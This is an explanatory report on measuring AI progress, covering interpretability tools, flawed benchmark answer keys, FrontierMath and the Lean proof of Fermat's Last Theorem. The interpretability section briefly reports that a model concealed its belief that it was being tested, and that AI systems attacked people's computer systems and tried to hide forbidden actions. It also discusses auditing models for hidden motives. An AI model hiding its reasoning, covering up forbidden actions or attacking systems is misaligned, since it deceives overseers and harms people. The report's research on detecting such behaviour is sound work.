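Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a range of classification tasks. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. They also looked promising at first for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results without them.

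The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. A progress forecast based on a curve like the one for Gemma could therefore mislead, since the curve could keep improving without the tool becoming more useful.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the dictionaries more directly by training an autoencoder on artificial data made from known features. The autoencoder recovered only 9 percent of them. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder trained to reconstruct its input may not find the features that produced it.

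These results do not rule out other uses for autoencoders. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher has to know in advance what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal something nobody expected. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders could be useful on tasks they did not test. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), the Anthropic team still called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

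### Methods that may not share the floor

The floor of 0.186 applies to describing activity as a sum of a few fixed dictionary items. Another method might have a lower floor or none. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

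Anthropic used this method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that caused the misbehavior.

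That is better evidence of usefulness than a variance score. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description can sound convincing and still be wrong. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the descriptions leave out.

Other researchers have gone back to studying the network's own neurons. Each neuron in a layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its current activity and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. These contributions add up to exactly what the neurons produce together, so no variance is left over. Researchers still have to explain each neuron, so "percent done" becomes the share of neurons that people can interpret.

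Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this share is already high. In an early image model called InceptionV1, researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata says that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. On this view, much of what looked like superposition came from weak tools and faults in the old architecture. Cammarata extends the argument to language models with up to trillions of parameters, and calls it a working hypothesis. If it is right, part of the problem that autoencoders were meant to solve did not exist.

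A percentage increase in loss can also make the damage sound smaller than it is. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a related Goodfire result that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raises the loss by 2.9 percent. For the invented model above, whose loss was 2.0, that is an increase of 0.058, which is about as bad as halving the training compute, though much better than losing nine-tenths of it.

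In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons, which can be used without any training, on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting a known kind of harm. Neurons were about as good as trained tools for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models.

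### From full explanation to particular problems

The two best-known industry teams in this field have moved away from trying to explain everything. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim and would work directly on safety problems, using practical tests to measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested had influenced his thinking.

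Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding" neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team wants to find out why.

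A partial explanation of a model may be enough to find a hidden motive. If a tool has a 30 percent chance of revealing the motive in any one transcript, and the chances are independent, an investigator with ten transcripts has a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The unexplained variance does not matter much as long as the motive is in the part the tool can describe.

Showing that a model has no hidden motive is much harder. If the dictionary lacks the relevant feature, an auditor cannot find it in any transcript, no matter how many they read. Wider autoencoders mostly fail on the same passages, so an auditor who repeats the search with a larger one may miss the feature again. A variance score does not measure how often the tool misses a motive, so to know how much to trust a clean result, auditors need to plant known motives in test models and count the misses.

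## Benchmark ceilings and errors in the tests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with an answer key or an automatic check. Because the total is known, "percent done" looks more trustworthy here than it does for a neural network. But when the best models reach 90 percent, a forecaster still has to find out whether the remaining questions are hard or faulty. Progress on hard questions may slow down or require a new method, while faulty questions will stop scores from rising even if the models keep improving.

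### How wrong answer keys set a ceiling

A model that answers a question correctly still loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. A perfect model would therefore score below 100 percent, and its score is the benchmark ceiling. If the key is wrong for 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the ceiling is 94 percent. A model that improves from 90 to 93 percent has then closed three quarters of the gap to the ceiling, although it seems to have closed only three tenths when the gap is measured to 100 percent.

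The failure rate is just as misleading. Measured against the answer key, it has fallen from 10 to 7 percent, but the model's mistakes on the 940 sound questions have fallen from 40 to 10. If scores rise by three points a year, a straight line from 93 percent would reach 100 percent in two years and four months, but the model would be answering every sound question correctly in four months.

The number of bad questions stays the same, but they make up more of the remainder as models improve:

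| Score | Sound questions missed | Questions with wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440 | 60 | 12% |
| 90% | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 93% | 10 | 60 | 86% |

Subtracting the percentage of flawed questions from 100 gives the lowest value a benchmark's ceiling could have, and some models may score above it. If a question has two right answers and the key lists only one, a perfect model will match the key about half the time. An imperfect model can match a wrong answer in the key by luck, or because the benchmark was in its training data.

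### MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject for errors. The experts asked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. They traced questions to their original sources where they could. More than 9 percent of the sample had an error. After adjusting for subject size, the team estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error, which puts the ceiling at 93.5 percent or above.

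The errors were unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57 percent of the questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. For one question, the marked answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Errors on this scale can change rankings. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th in virology on all the questions and joint first on the ones without errors.

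Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent on all the virology questions and 91 percent on the sound ones, so it must have matched the answer key on more than a third of the flawed ones. Some of the flawed questions were only unclear, so a good model could still pick the expected answer. In law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, which Gema and colleagues consider possible evidence of memorisation.

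*When the Test Stops Telling the Truth* (Ghosh, 2026) lists MMLU scores of 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, 92.3 percent for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and 92.5 percent for the later GPT-5. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 closed 43 percent of the gap to a perfect score, or 83 percent of the gap to a ceiling of 93.5 percent. GPT-5 then gained only 0.2 points, but o1 had left only 1.2 points to gain below that ceiling.

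MMLU is now mainly of historical interest. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists even MMLU's harder successor, MMLU-Pro, as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### Humanity's Last Exam

GPT-5 was far ahead of o1 on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built this set of 2,500 expert-level questions because models had passed 90 percent on tests like MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that o1 scored 8.0 percent and GPT-5 25.3 percent. Part of that difference arose because the test's creators left out questions that models of the time could answer.

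This way of choosing questions also selects for questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models and went to human reviewers. Suppose 5 percent of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 85 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the models "fail" all 50 with wrong keys and about 142 sound ones. The filter lets through 19 percent of submissions, about the same share as in the real exam, and 26 percent of those have wrong keys, up from 5 percent before filtering. Human reviewers therefore need to be very thorough.

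The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer is oganesson, but people have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element is probably a solid.

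The exam's organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent when one expert's objection was enough to flag a question.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and this produced 1,143 revised ones. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because experts disagreed or the question relied on an unstated assumption.

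Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, which does not affect scores. The table shows accuracy on text-only questions before and after correction. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
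| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about 26 percent of the total. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. This is close to the FutureHouse estimate, although that estimate covered only two subjects.

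These gains may be slightly too large. AI models helped find the errors and suggest corrections, so the new answer keys could be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. However, experts made the final decision on every change.

The original HLE is now a legacy test too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

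### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the description of a problem and the code, and has to write a change that passes tests it isn't shown. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from a set of 1,699, with three engineers reviewing each one to remove unfair tests.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a solution failed unless it named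 a new function "get_annotation". Other tests checked for features that the description did not include.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the ceiling would be 83.6 percent, and the top score of 80.9 would be less than three points below it. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out, which it seemed to remember from the project's release notes. In a separate test, all the leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

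Memorised answers to flawed problems can hide a model's failures on sound ones. If a model scores 80.9 percent and 31 of its successes are on flawed problems, it has solved about 373 of the 418 sound problems. It has failed the other 45 or so, which makes its real gap nine points. The gap would be three points if all its successes were on sound problems, while the raw score suggests 19.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In a later audit, OpenAI reported that the top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. It also found about 30 percent of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. If all the broken tasks were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score above about 70 percent, so models must have passed some of them through memory, lucky guesses or overly lenient tests.

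Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Epoch had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark. The coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index are now Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the change.

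### Measuring saturation

Saturation is a wider problem than wrong answer keys. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls a benchmark saturated if its scores cannot reliably separate the best models and the top scores are close to the ceiling. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the scores cannot separate the models but are still well below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when someone finds a better method. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

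Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores as fractions and *n* is the number of test items, then:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α]

Index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the scores. An index near 1 means the difference is small compared with chance variation. The researchers call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

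The exponent *α* controls how much the size of the test counts. At 1, every item counts in full. The researchers chose a default of 0.5, which makes 1,000 items count as about 32, so that the index would not depend too strongly on test size.

This choice matters a lot. Suppose the top score on a 1,000-item test is 95 percent and the fifth is 94 percent. With the default, the standard error is 0.057, the one-point gap is 0.17 standard errors, and the index is 0.97, which is very high. With all 1,000 items counted in full, the standard error is 0.010, the gap is 0.98 standard errors, and the index is 0.38, which is only moderate. At a top score of 95 percent, the top five models must be within about 3.8 points of each other for the test to count as highly saturated under the default, and within 0.6 points under a full count.

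The formula also ignores the ceiling. Scores of 40 and 39 percent on the same test give an index of 0.99, which is higher than the index for scores of 95 and 94. The index therefore measures how closely the top models are bunched, and cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to separate because good estimates of the ceiling are rare.

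Of 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that major developers used in their reports, 29 had high or very high saturation on the index, including 14 with very high saturation. Some of the 29 may have stagnated, so a forecaster should not assume that AI has nearly solved the tasks in all of them.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old had high saturation, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula for saturation includes the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

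Several common precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks that required open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and multilingual ones appeared less saturated only because they were newer. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help either, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks kept them private, too few to rule out a useful effect. Private questions may still be worthwhile to prevent the memorisation that OpenAI found.

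### Whether the hardest questions hold the signal

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) take a more favourable view of the last few percent. They argue that as models improve, the useful information in a benchmark concentrates in its hardest questions, which only a few experts can write. If every leading model solves the same 900 of 1,000 questions, ignoring the other 100 would discard the only questions that can still separate the models' scores.

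In their model, the value of a question is *φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*), where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how much models or their developers have already been exposed to the question. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty equals ability, so questions far too easy or far too hard reveal little. They also assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, so a benchmark becomes more expensive to renew as AI improves.

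The conclusion about hard questions follows from the assumed shape of *φ*, not from benchmark results. The paper's data are about pay and come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. They cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The higher pay suggests that expert judgment is scarce, but not that hard questions measure AI better. Micro1 also has an interest in the conclusion because it supplies such experts.

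The formula for a question's value has no term for a wrong answer key. If every model is marked wrong because of the key, the scores look the same as if the question were too hard for all of them. Esposito and Zhang say that experts may disagree about the right answers to hard questions. The hardest questions can therefore hold both most of the remaining signal and most of the errors. Giving hard questions extra weight, as Ghosh suggests, would also give those errors extra weight unless someone has checked the keys.

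Easy questions can also separate good models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four. The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on single attempts, but 80.5 to 92.4 percent when they had to succeed four times out of four within a family. Much of that wider spread comes from raising the single-attempt scores to the fourth power, which turns 0.96 into 0.85 and 0.98 into 0.92, but the stricter scoring makes small differences in reliability easier to see.

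### How to tell hard questions from bad ones

A forecaster can start with the questions that every strong model misses and ask experts to solve them without seeing the answer key. OpenAI did nearly this in its audit, but chose the problems using only one model. Of the 138 problems it examined, 56 had no serious flaw. Those 56 make up 11 percent of the benchmark and are a better basis for a forecast than the 19 percent that the best model failed.

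This requires results for each question, which developers rarely publish. Stanford AIMS Lab has released such data for HLE, covering 19 models and 1,792 questions. The data include only 39 percent of the possible pairings of model and question, or about seven models per question, so few strong models may have tried a question that every model with a recorded result missed.

The experts should also check a random sample of questions that models get right. Otherwise they will miss errors that raise scores, such as a programming test that accepts a faulty solution. They should not be told which questions models got right or wrong, because they may be too quick to find fault with questions they expect to be bad.

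Answers marked wrong can help reviewers choose which questions to check first. If models from different companies all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. If their answers all differ, the question is more likely to be hard or unclear. Agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. High confidence in an answer marked wrong is another reason to check the question. On the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so many of the confident answers marked wrong had probably been right.

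The most direct test is to repair the questions and run the models again. GPT-5.2 fell 66.6 points short of a perfect score on the original HLE. Repairing the questions raised its score by 10 points, so errors that experts could fix accounted for about 15 percent of its apparent remainder in early 2026. The other 85 percent came from hard questions and some of the 689 that experts could not settle. Until somebody settles those, a forecaster should give HLE's ceiling as a range.

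## Mathematics problems that AI solved sooner than forecast

FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, also had many faulty questions. After its makers repaired them in June 2026, AI models solved nearly the whole test, years before most forecasters expected. This is probably the best evidence that the last part of a problem isn't always slow to solve.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics tests could no longer separate the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. A specialist typically needs several hours, and sometimes several days, to solve one problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model scores a point only if it submits a short program that returns the right answer. The answer is usually a large integer or a complicated expression, so guessing almost never works.

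The Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) compares FrontierMath's Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory research that doctoral students encounter early on. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into a question with a checkable answer.

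The early Tier 4 scores below come from AI World and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The 40 and 94 percent figures come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and apparently refer to the first three tiers.

| Date | Best score, Tiers 1–3 | Best score, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | not yet released |
| July 2025 | – | 6.3% |
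| October 2025 | 29% | 13% |
| End of 2025 | 40% | – |
| September 2026 | 94% | 97.6% |

The mathematician Terence Tao expected the Tier 3 problems to "resist AIs for several years". Igor Pak of UCLA thought that AI would solve some problems within five or ten years and might not solve others for 50. Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI could take decades to solve some of Tier 4.

Tier 4 lasted 14 months, until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem in it that no AI had solved before, in September 2026. Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, but each of the 41 has now been solved by at least one model. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

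### What was within reach in October 2025

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated how many problems in Tiers 1–3 the models of the time could solve if run repeatedly. The estimate was limited to those models, so a score of 94 percent is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

Epoch ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times. GPT-5 solved an average of 29 percent of the problems in one run and 35 percent in two runs combined. Across all 32 runs, it solved 46 percent. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50 percent. Across these and all other runs Epoch had on file, models had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57 percent, at least once. To reach the 70 percent figure, Epoch allowed 7 more points for unlimited reruns of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for unlimited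 reruns of everything else.

The later scores came from new models, so they do not contradict this. The same article repeated an Epoch projection that the best score would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026. But the estimate would have been a poor guide to how long the remaining problems would stay unsolved. A model that scores 94 percent must have solved many problems that no model had solved in October 2025, more than a third of the test if Todd's figure is for Tiers 1–3.

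Some of those problems had no correct answer on record in October 2025. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, whereas the October estimate had allowed for 10 percent. If most of the flags were right, the highest possible score on the original test was roughly 70 percent, and Epoch may partly have been measuring that limit. Running GPT-5 on the corrected problems would show how much of the later rise came from the corrections.

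### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events), AI experts, the public, the heads of AI companies and himself. His FrontierMath forecast came from a panel he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
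|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI agents complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
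| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, about 28 years before their median date. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

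Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's FrontierMath and programming forecasts were higher than most, so most people's forecasts were further off than the table shows.

Several of these misses could have a single cause. AI started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and others may have done the same. Forecasts about the wider economy held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

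Todd also blames his failure to fully appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Measuring progress in odds treats low scores in much the same way, and it also works near 100 percent. At the end of 2025, extending FrontierMath's rise from 2 to 40 percent in a straight line would have given a forecast of about 64 percent for September 2026, while assuming steady growth in the odds would have given about 86 percent. The second forecast is much closer to the score of 94 percent, though the repairs to the test probably helped raise that score.

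Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, had to revise a forecast within weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the length of the software tasks that AI agents would complete with a 50 percent success rate by the end of the year. Length was measured by how long a task would take a human. The record was about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Counted in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

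The 12-hour estimate is weak evidence by itself, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the number literally. She also points out that METR's tests had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

### The last theorem on a list of 100

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The remaining task was to formalise it, which means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check.

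Freek Wiedijk's page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks progress on formalizing a "top 100" list of theorems from 1999. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last to be formalized, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London confirmed in *FLT*, a post on his blog, Xena. The count was 98 in *Formalising Fermat* (Buzzard, 2022) and reached 99 by 2024, about 25 years after the list appeared. That time is a poor measure of difficulty, since most of the theorems are at undergraduate or master's level. Wiedijk's page marks a few as difficult and quotes an expert who thought the others "not a serious challenge" for someone with a week or two to spare.

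Human formalisers expected the last one, Fermat's Last Theorem, to take years. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise a modern proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and the project had been running for just over eight months when he described it in *Formalizing Fermat* (2025). Even five years might not have been enough, because the project did not at first aim for a complete verification (Commelin, 2024, *Remaining 100 theorems*).

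Anthropic published a complete proof in September 2026. Its first attempts had failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) and their collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies. The agents used it to choose what to prove next, so dozens of them could work in parallel without each remembering the whole project. Plain-language descriptions helped them find and reuse one another's results.

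In 11 days the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 theorems, 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. Humans guided the mathematics only through occasional remarks about priorities, but the agents also had a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard thinks the result shows a great deal about formalisation but nothing about mathematics itself.

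Ninety-nine of the 100 theorems on Wiedijk's list were done before the agents started, but measured by length of proof, the list may have been less than half done. The Fermat proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, Lean's main library, which contains many of the other theorems and a lot of mathematics that isn't on the list. Machine-written proofs may be longer than they need to be, but the last theorem could still have been more work than the other 99 together. It was hard, and the agents finished it in 11 days because they worked much faster than people had.

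### Why these problems fell quickly

Fast checking helped in both cases. When Wiles first presented his proof in 1993, experts took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed another year to repair it. An agent working in Lean can check each step as soon as it writes it. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that clear success criteria also make it easier for developers to improve models through reinforcement learning. But automatic checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem.

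Attempts have also become cheap. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36 in total. On the previous batch, OpenAI's model had answered five correctly for $117. A more elaborate system built on Astra answered nine correctly for $1,888.

But retries don't help much if the model has almost no chance of success on each try. Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. A calculation in the same article helps explain why a better model can succeed where retries fail. If a problem takes *k* steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability *pᵏ*. For *p* = 0.5 and ten steps, that is 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 tries for an even chance. If a new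 model raises *p* to 0.9, it has a 35 percent chance on the first try. The same improvement raises the chance of solving a two-step problem from 25 to 81 percent, a much smaller relative gain.

This works only if hard problems are made up of the same kinds of steps as easy ones. The Fermat proof was made up of such steps once the agents had divided it into thousands of smaller theorems. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are also bundles of shorter tasks, but she thinks a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture might be an exception.

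Growing computing power probably improved the models and increased the number of attempts people could afford. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. It isn't clear how much of the rise in FrontierMath scores came from more computing power and how much from better training methods.

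Outside mathematics, these conditions often hold only in part. A self-driving car company may need millions of miles to find out whether it has fixed a rare failure, and a failed attempt can hurt someone. The genome laboratories had cheap, fast-growing sequencing capacity, but short reads did not work on long repeats. Software is closer to mathematics because programs can test other programs, but progress in one field does not carry over evenly to the other. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. Office work is harder to check automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

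### The problems still open

Mathematics also has problems that AI still rarely solves. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 of the 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to write a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

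With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems on the list. It solved one of these on all six attempts and another on all four, while 172 attempts at other problems on the list produced no solutions. At that level of ability, a few more attempts would probably not have added many solutions.

The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary research. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a solution but run out of money before formalising it.

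By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of more than 700 proofs. Such releases do not reveal a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Bloom's list avoids part of this problem because he fixed it in advance, so anyone can count the 51 that remain. But because so many of the 17 solutions came from one release, two months of results are a poor basis for estimating how fast the rest will be solved.

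## AI agents at 50 percent and 99 percent reliability

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. An agent that succeeds half the time is already useful if a computer can check the result, as Lean checks a proof, because the agent can keep trying. An agent that pays invoices or edits medical records may have to succeed 99 times in 100, because nobody will check every result. Forecasters want to know how long it will take agents to get from 50 to 99 percent on tasks of the same length. Two simple models give an estimate of about two to four years, but both extrapolate far beyond the success rates anyone has measured well.

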